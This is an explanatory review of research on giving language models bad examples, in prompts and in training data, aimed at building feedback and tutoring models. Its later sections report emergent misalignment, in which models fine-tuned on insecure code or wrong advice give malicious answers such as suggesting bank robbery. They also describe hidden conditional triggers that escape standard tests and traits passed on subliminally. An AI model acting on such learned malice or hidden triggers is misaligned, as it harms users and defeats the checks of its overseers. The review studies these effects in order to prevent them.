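A bad example in a prompt can help a capable model, especially if the prompt labels it as bad and puts a better version beside it. If nothing marks the example as wrong, models often copy it. Most of the evidence comes from problem-solving tasks, and much less comes from tasks where models write feedback.

Showing a model examples in its prompt is called in-context learning. The examples change the model's distribution over comments from p(comment | work) to p(comment | work, examples), but they don't change its parameters. A developer can undo a bad choice by deleting the example, but the model has to process the examples again every time it's used.

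### Four ways to use a bad comment

A developer can show a false comment alone, with or without a warning. The other options are to put it beside a good comment, to explain what is wrong with it, or to leave it out and give the model a rule drawn from it. A prompt with a bad and a good comment might look like this:

> Work: 3(x+2) = 15, so 3x+2 = 15, 3x = 13, x = 13/3.
> Bad comment: You divided 13 by 3 wrongly.
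> Good comment: The 3 must also multiply the 2.
>
> Write a good comment on this work: 2(x+1) = 9, so 2x+2 = 9, 2x = 7, x = 3.

To explain the mistake, the developer would add a line after the bad comment:

> Why it is bad: 13 divided by 3 is 13/3, so the division is right. The mistake is in the first step.

A rule might be "Check the steps in order and comment on the first one that doesn't follow."

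The new student expanded the bracket correctly but got the division wrong, since 7/2 is 3.5. A model that imitates the good comment will wrongly blame the bracket, and one that has only learned not to blame the division will miss the error. The explanation and the rule make it clearer that the model should check each step.

### Wrong solutions beside right ones

Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four example questions, each with a right explanation followed by one labelled wrong. They made the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers or names in the right ones. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, rose from 69.2% with only right explanations to 79.0% with both. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions, it rose from 40.8% to 56.8%.

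These gains may not be real. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, tried to reproduce them and found that the GSM8K scores depended heavily on the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text. After simple improvements to this code, scores changed by more than 10 points and the wrong explanations gave no advantage. The code may also have missed some correct answers in the original experiments, which could explain why examples with right explanations did worse there than examples with just the answers on three of the seven tests.

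In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with seven models and four sets of maths problems. Each prompt had eight example problems. One version gave only right answers, another put a wrong answer before each right one, and a third also included GPT-4's explanation of the mistake. The wrong answers were real attempts by weaker models. The table shows the average advantage of giving both wrong and right answers without explanations.

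| Task | Compared with right answers only | Compared with added explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an answer is right | +5.6 points | +6.2 points |
| Correct a wrong answer | +4.4 points | +2.2 points |
| Solve a new problem | +1.6 points | +1.9 points |

Adding wrong answers makes a prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues also tried fourteen right examples instead of eight. The eight pairs of right and wrong answers still did better in over 80% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the explanations constrained the models unnecessarily.

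The effect varied widely by model and problem set. About half of the average gain in judging answers came from two models on the hardest problems, where both had scored very badly when the prompt showed only right answers. Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger models, got worse at judging answers to the two harder sets of problems, with its score falling from 66.6 to 56.6 on one and from 31.7 to 19.2 on the other.

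Developers can also use this approach without supplying any examples. *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (2024) describes asking a model to produce its own wrong answer to guide its reasoning.

### Rules drawn from mistakes

Zhang and colleagues think that the important step is to state the lesson explicitly. Their method, LEAP, works as follows:

1. The model attempts each of a few example problems 15 times.
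2. It compares each wrong attempt with the right answer and writes down a general lesson.
3. In one version, it condenses the lessons into about five rules.
4. The developer adds the lessons or rules to an ordinary prompt with the right examples.

The wrong attempts don't appear in the final prompt, so the model can't copy them. LEAP raised GPT-4's accuracy by up to 7.5 points on DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, and by up to 3.3 points on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts. The gain on maths was at most one point.

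Weaker models benefited less. Llama 2 70B solved 52.5% of GSM8K problems without the lessons and at most 51.0% with them, even when GPT-4 wrote them. Llama could apparently produce useful lessons but didn't follow them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* likewise notes that negative examples in prompts help less when models are poor at reasoning or following instructions. Gemini Pro's accuracy on HotpotQA also fell with lessons, from 28.3% to as low as 23.7%, which Zhang and colleagues blame on lessons that were too closely tied to the examples.

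In 2026 most work of this kind has been on agents, which can store notes from one task for later ones. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares lessons from successful and failed runs on two benchmarks. Lessons from failures helped more than lessons from successes, and using both helped most. But when the agent had only the lessons from failures, without the evidence behind them, its performance got worse in more cases than with any other set of lessons (just over 9% on each benchmark). The paper recommends keeping the record of the failed run so that the agent can check a lesson before relying on it.

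Failures may be best stored as general principles. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that short records of past attempts worked best when the attempts had succeeded, but that with DeepSeek-V3.2, general principles worked best when they came from failures. One likely reason is that a principle, unlike a record of a failed attempt, gives the agent nothing to imitate.

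Smaller models can now benefit from bad examples too. *Learning from Failures* (2026) reports that small tool-using agents did consistently worse when researchers removed the failures from the agents' memory.

Notes from failures seem especially useful for reminding a model what it tends to leave out. In one task from *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent had to collect ten pieces of evidence. Without notes, it chose tools that covered only 20% of what the task required. With notes from failures, it covered 80% in ten turns, but notes from successes got it to the same coverage in five. None of these runs produced a fully correct final answer. A code reviewer might similarly use previously missed errors as a checklist, which would do more to prevent missed errors than invented ones.

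### When models copy the mistake

An early experiment suggested that bad reasoning in examples does little harm. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) used prompts in which every worked example had invalid reasoning. According to Chia and colleagues' summary, these prompts performed similarly to prompts with valid reasoning. But in the example they reproduce, the invalid reasoning still ends in the right answer, so the model has no wrong answer to copy.

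Showing a model wrong answers is riskier. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put uncorrected wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked the models to solve the same problem. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On 43 geometry problems, accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

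Repetition made this worse. In small open models, one wrong answer reduced accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five repeats reduced it by 24% to 62%. After five repeats on a set of four-option science questions, 65% to 94% of the models' wrong choices matched the planted answer, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Nam and colleagues had chosen the planted answers at random, so the matches weren't simply the models' usual mistakes.

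These wrong answers were to the same question the model had to solve, which makes them easier to copy than an example about another student's work. But a feedback model's input often includes a student's wrong answer to the question at hand, so the model may accept that answer even if the prompt contains no examples.

Nam and colleagues reduced the problem by including wrong answers in the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for right answers. On a social reasoning test that included three earlier wrong replies, a small Qwen model trained this way scored 69.0%, compared with 48.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The training didn't reliably make models better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

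Models copy good examples too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts at one coding problem. When the conversation contained five copies of a correct program, all 50 attempts were identical. A feedback model that always sees the same good comments may write near-copies of them. It could help to use different examples each time, as CuREV+ did with good comments when rewriting poor ones.

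### Telling a model what not to write

Some prompts just forbid a mistake, but this can backfire because the prompt has to mention the mistake. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) told chatbots to avoid a topic in conversations that tended to lead towards it. The table shows how often the chatbots brought it up anyway.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
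|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction did not help the OpenHermes models, but it prevented more than half of GPT-4's mentions. Training on preference pairs lowered OpenHermes 13B's mention rate to 15% when the instruction was given, so models can learn to follow this kind of instruction.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examines when the small model Qwen2.5-7B fails to follow instructions not to use a word. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for a particular word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and then forbade it. The model used the forbidden word 44% of the time when it had originally given the word a probability of at least 80%, and 5% of the time when that probability was below 20%.

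Rana's figures imply that the instruction still lowered the probability of the most likely words by about 56 percentage points on average, but raised the probability of the least likely words by less than one point. A long list of forbidden comments may therefore achieve little if the model would rarely have made most of them.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that the size of the backfire effect varied among nine open models, with hardly any in GPT-OSS-20B. Their main measure compares a forbidden word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after much more text. Some of the effect may therefore occur because a recently mentioned word is more likely, whether or not the prompt forbids it.

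It is also easier to stop a model from using a word than from making a false claim, which it can reword. If a student divided 13 by 3 correctly, a model told not to write "You divided 13 by 3 wrongly" could write "Check your last step" and mislead the student just as badly.

### Labels, order and the choice of examples

Labels and corrections probably explain much of why bad examples helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Alazraki and colleagues put a right answer after every wrong one, while Nam and colleagues gave the models no sign that anything was wrong. But the experiments also differ in other ways, so they don't show how much a label alone would help.

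Changing the order of examples can also substantially affect models' predictions, according to earlier work cited in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Chia and colleagues put the right explanation first and Alazraki and colleagues put the wrong answer first, but their experiments are too different to show which order is better. Putting the good comment last seems sensible, since it is then the example closest to the new comment.

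More examples don't always help, even if they are all correct. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 sentences labelled as positive or negative. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. The models got worse at classifying ordinary sentences, sometimes doing worse than with no examples. The drop was larger for smaller models and when a larger share of the examples was altered. The models may have learned to expect a reversal. A prompt full of bracket mistakes could have a similar effect on a tutor, so prompts need some examples of correct work, just as training data do.

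It may help to choose bad examples that match the mistake the model is about to make. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) describes a way to do this for questions about images. The model first answers the question, and the system then searches for past cases where the model wrongly gave a similar answer. The system adds these cases to the prompt with the right answers, labelled as "tricky examples", and the model answers again. Similarly, if a feedback system's first draft blames the division, the system could retrieve earlier cases where that criticism was false and add them to the prompt.

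Worked examples of any kind can be unnecessary for models that already reason at length before answering. *From Harm to Help* (2025) examines cases where such examples made these models' results worse.

### Do the results carry over to feedback?

One part of Alazraki and colleagues' study comes close to testing feedback. The models had to explain their reasoning before judging whether a maths answer was right. Four annotators rated 300 of these explanations as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2), without knowing which prompt had produced them.

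| Examples in the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.68 |
| Wrong and right answers | 0.98 |
| Wrong and right answers with explanations | 1.01 |

In one problem, the model had to judge a solution that never worked out the number of fish in each of two aquariums. When the prompt contained only right answers, the model approved the solution and invented an answer of 14, though the correct number is 7. It pointed out that the solution was incomplete when the prompt also included wrong answers.

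Wrong answers in the prompt may help here mainly by making the model less likely to approve everything, as flawed work in a critic's training data does. Even with the best prompts, the explanations were only "fair" on average.

Written criteria may be more useful than examples. In *LLMCrit*, Yuan, Liu and Gallé (2024) collected 83 criteria for judging research-paper introductions, Reddit posts and Python code, and prepared 332 examples of feedback, many of them on texts with planted faults. The table shows how many helpful comments GPT-4 made on these criteria across 100 texts of each kind.

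| What the prompt included | Introductions | Reddit posts | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request for feedback | 542 | 589 | 481 |
| Criteria | 983 | 1,267 | 1,494 |
| Examples | 666 | 904 | 1,043 |
| Criteria and examples | 656 | 873 | 1,120 |

Criteria alone gave the highest count in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. When shown examples, the models sometimes commented on the text in the example instead of the new text, particularly when the examples were long. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that some praise in the example feedback made the models less critical.

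The scoring favours prompts that include criteria, because it counts how many of those same criteria the feedback covers. The plain request was also at a disadvantage because the model answered it only once, while with the other prompts it went through each text several times, looking at a different aspect each time (14 for Python). Examples did better on quality than on quantity, and usually raised the share of criticisms that were helpful, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Another model, Claude 2, judged helpfulness and agreed with human annotators about 89% of the time.

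The bad examples in both studies were flawed work. Neither study showed the model a false critique beside a sound one and measured whether its new critiques were true. A false critique could be harder to learn from than a wrong solution, because the model can't recognise it as false without checking the work it comments on. If a developer tries this, it is probably worth including an explanation of why the critique is false, such as "the division is right", even though explanations added little in maths.

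A developer could test this without any training by giving one model the same few hundred pieces of work with three different prompts. The first would contain only the criteria, the second would add good comments, and the third would also include bad comments, labelled as bad. People would still have to check the model's comments, and the test should include plenty of correct work to show whether the bad examples make the model invent errors.

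## Do harmful examples call for a different rule from incorrect ones?

Developers have good reason to exclude harmful feedback from a model's training targets more strictly than incorrect feedback. They have less reason to exclude harmful work that the model reads and comments on, because a model that has read little abusive text is worse at recognising it.

### Why harm is harder to check

A reviewer can use an answer key to show that "You divided 13 by 3 wrongly" is false, but not to decide whether "Wrong again. Redo the first step." is harmful. A programmer might find that comment curt, while a struggling ten-year-old might give up on maths after reading it. The right label depends on who will read the feedback, and two careful reviewers can disagree.

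Intent also matters, because a good critique of a hateful essay discusses hatred without expressing it, and a filter that only checks for hateful words would delete the critique. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic for each of five kinds of harm, which requires some understanding of a text's purpose.

A harmful comment can also do more damage than an incorrect one. Suppose a tutor model writes 1,000 comments, of which 200 are false and one is cruel enough to make a pupil drop the subject. If each false comment does one unit of harm and the cruel one does 500, the cruel comment does more harm than all the false ones combined. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might accept a harm filter that deletes many sound comments for each harmful one it catches.

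Some harmful text is dangerous because of what it teaches. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of pre-training data produced models that still lacked this knowledge after people tampered with them. This is probably the clearest case for strict removal, since a model can't reveal information it never learned. The finding has little bearing on rude feedback, but it could matter for a model that reviews biology papers.

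### When narrow bad data changes the whole model

By the earlier arithmetic, a model trained on one insult in every thousand comments would insult about one student in a thousand. Emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour to unrelated subjects, suggests the damage can be much wider.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. The training data contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning.

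Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, education and maths, and give each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and tested each resulting model with 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

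Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

This blurs the line between incorrect and harmful, since few people would call a wrong answer to a maths question harmful. But GPT-4o wrote these answers to be wrong on purpose, and every answer in a set was wrong. Ordinary human-written data made models broadly misaligned only if the models had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Honest mistakes in feedback are therefore less worrying than deliberately false feedback, such as the corrupted replies some developers make for preference pairs.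 None of these experiments trained a model on false critiques.

The exact rates are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that most tests use about fifty questions or fewer, that the results depend on the judge and its threshold, and that a model that has simply become less capable can look misaligned.

### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) found GPT-4o less sensitive to wrong data. Its charts show noticeable effects on the model's moral behaviour only when more than 75% of the finance, health or law data was wrong, and none for code. The text is inconsistent about smaller shares, so it isn't a safe basis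 for a threshold.

Any threshold also depends on how developers test the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting bad data can leave hidden triggers, just as inoculation prompting can. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and they still saw some misalignment with 5% insecure code.

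In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. If a tutoring model's training data were sound except for malicious comments on algebra, general safety questions might not reveal the problem, and only pupils asking about algebra would see it.

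A filter that catches only some of the bad examples may achieve little. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They estimated how much each example contributed to misalignment, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
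| The most influential 20% | 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Removing the 20% of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference to how misaligned the model became, so the examples rated most harmful aren't always the ones that matter most. About 300 examples, 5% of the set, made the model as misaligned as the full set did. Neither case included any good advice, so 5% bad data might not have the same effect when the rest of the data is good.

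Filtering has looked better on more realistic data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested it on 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had already passed content moderation. The researchers removed the examples that seemed likely to cause misalignment, then compared this with no filtering, filtering with a simpler classifier, and randomly removing half the data. Training on the data left by their filter added the least misalignment in all four models, tying with the classifier in one. Random removal was the worst of the four options in three models, so the benefit didn't come from training on less data.

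### Causes and remedies

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The most important feature was a "toxic persona", which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pre-training, including bad ones. When every training answer is bad advice, they suggest, the model can easily lower its loss by becoming more like a bad character, and it picks up that character's other habits too.

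Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

If bad data affects a model through a character shared across subjects, spreading the data over many subjects may not dilute its effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed amount of bad data did more damage when it covered more topics, in the one model tested. Scattered mistakes damage a feedback model's accuracy less than repeated ones, but malicious comments may damage a model's general behaviour more when they are scattered.

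The misalignment can be easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that requests resembling code could still bring out misalignment after training on 10,000 good examples of ordinary conversation.

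Developers can also intervene during the harmful training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several ways to do this. One penalizes the model for moving too far from its original predictions, but this kept it from learning three of the four levels of a harmless algebra task. Inoculation prompting and mixing in safe examples didn't have this drawback.

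Wang and colleagues' persona feature might provide an earlier warning than the usual tests. It became much more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

### What a model loses when harmful text is removed

The main argument against removing all harmful text is that feedback models sometimes have to judge it. A model that reviews forum posts, school essays or another chatbot's answers needs to recognise insults, including indirect ones.

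In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) filtered toxic pages out of two large pre-training datasets. Models trained on the remaining pages wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying toxicity. Filtering out low-quality pages instead made models more likely to write toxic text, so a quality filter can't replace a filter for harmful text. SLUNG's loss masking is one way to reduce toxic output without making models worse at identifying toxicity.

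Toxicity filtering can also marginalise minority dialects and mentions of minority identities, as found in two studies cited by the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023). A tutor model trained on the remaining text might be worse at understanding some of its pupils.

More recent pre-training experiments add another argument for keeping some toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the share of toxic text in the training data from 0% to 20%. Models trained on more toxic text were more toxic before any intervention. But when the researchers tried to reduce toxicity through prompts or by adjusting the models' internal activity, a model trained on data that was 10% toxic improved more than one trained on clean text and ended up less toxic. This is probably because a model has to represent toxicity clearly before anyone can steer it away from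 toxic output.

*Deep Ignorance* cites this result and a similar one, in which safety-trained models sometimes resisted certain attacks less well if harmful content had been filtered out of their pre-training data. The paper suggests that filtering works well for dangerous knowledge but less well for toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a model can't easily work out a missing technical fact but can produce an insult from ordinary words.

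*Safety Pretraining* (2025) offers an alternative to removing harmful text or keeping it unchanged, which is to rewrite it so that it explains the harm and keeps the useful information. A developer of a feedback model could similarly turn a cruel comment into an example that explains why the comment is cruel.

Adding good examples may also do more than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), filtering discussion of AI out of the training text reduced misaligned answers. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced them far more, from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. Adding a similar share of documents about misaligned AI systems raised the rate to 51%. These tests measured how a model acts as an AI system, so they don't show that kind comments would offset cruel ones in an AI tutor's training data.

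Developers still filter their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data before pre-training, then training the model separately for safety.

### Which uses of harmful examples are acceptable?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, give a clear rule for fine-tuning. Harmful answers should never serve as examples of what to write. The researchers allow three other roles:

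- **Detector:** Harmful answers can train a separate, deliberately unsafe model that helps to spot risky text. The bad text is a target here, but this model never answers users.
- **Repelling term:** Training can push the main model away from harmful answers.
- **Testing:** Harmful prompts can show how a model behaves under pressure. Chen and colleagues also include training safety classifiers here.

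For the repelling term, they combine three gradients, each of which describes how the loss on one kind of example changes as the model's parameters change:

g = g_task + ρ_safe g_safe − ρ_harm g_harm

Training moves the parameters against g, which lowers the loss on the task and on safe answers and, because of the minus sign, raises it on harmful ones. The two ρ values set the weights of the safe and harmful terms. The harmful term is the plain, unbounded penalty described earlier, so a developer would have to keep ρ_harm small or cap the penalty.

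Chen and colleagues' main method, DualSelect, uses safe answers instead of this term. It finds safe answers that the new training data would make the model less likely to give. It then drops the training examples that conflict most with those answers, keeping about 90% of the text, and also pushes the model towards the safe answers at each update.

DualSelect was tested on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. After standard fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 52.8% of harmful requests. DualSelect cut this to 15.8%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.1 points, to 5.8%.

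The filtering accounts for much of the gain. Judge models compared each version's answers with those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, so a score of 50% means no improvement. A version that dropped examples at random scored 56.6%, DualSelect without the extra push scored 82.4%, and the full method scored 88.0%.

The rule suits feedback models well if developers apply it separately to the work and to the feedback on it. An abusive essay can be the context for a critique that explains what is abusive about it. An abusive critique can be used to train a filter, as the rejected half of a preference pair, or to test the finished model, but it shouldn't be a target for the model that will write to students. The same rule is a sensible default for incorrect critiques, but with more room for exceptions. In the Critique Fine-Tuning experiment, training on GPT-4o's critiques improved problem-solving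 even though about a fifth of them were inaccurate. A few more false comments may be acceptable in exchange for much more data, but it's hard to argue the same for cruel comments.

### Can harmless-looking critiques pass on bad traits?

Filtering can remove harmful examples only if the harm is visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where it isn't, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then removed any output that referred to the trait. A student trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

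The student and teacher started from the same base model. The usual explanation is that a trait slightly changes everything a model writes, in ways that depend on its parameters. A student that starts with the same parameters becomes more like the teacher when it learns to copy those changes, while a different model would associate them with something else or with nothing.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested text that is closer to written feedback than number sequences are. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase ordinary sentences. They kept only paraphrases that another model judged faithful, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. The copy's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points compared with a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The rise was 11.1 points for eagles and under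 4 for the other three animals. When every sentence said something unpleasant about dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

A critique can therefore be true, polite and relevant, and still carry a trait of the model that wrote it. Suppose a developer finds that a tutor model shows contempt for weak pupils, keeps only its accurate and courteous comments, and trains a new copy of the same base model on them. The new tutor might still show some of that contempt. Nobody has tested this with critiques, and a preference for dolphins is a much simpler trait than contempt for weak pupils.

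Using a teacher with a different base model should reduce the risk. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions, but a Nemotron student gained nothing from a Qwen teacher.

The condition isn't absolute, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of tests with versions of Pythia-160M, a very small model. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and measured the gain in those students.

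| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every comparison | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models was usually tiny, but one student in the last row gained 61 points.

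Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they updated all the parameters, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect mostly vanished if the system prompt changed after training. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Feedback models often get the same instructions in training and in use, so this finding gives little reason to expect the effect to vanish in them.

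A model may pick up traits from scores as well as text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model picked up hidden traits from the scores of a judge built on the same base model. Tang and colleagues also found that traits transfer in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the text. Reusing a few hundred different texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

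Checking critiques one at a time can't rule out this kind of transfer. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for bad traits. Before training a critic on another model's critiques, even the best ones, developers would then test how that model behaves toward people, including in situations that never appear in the critiques.
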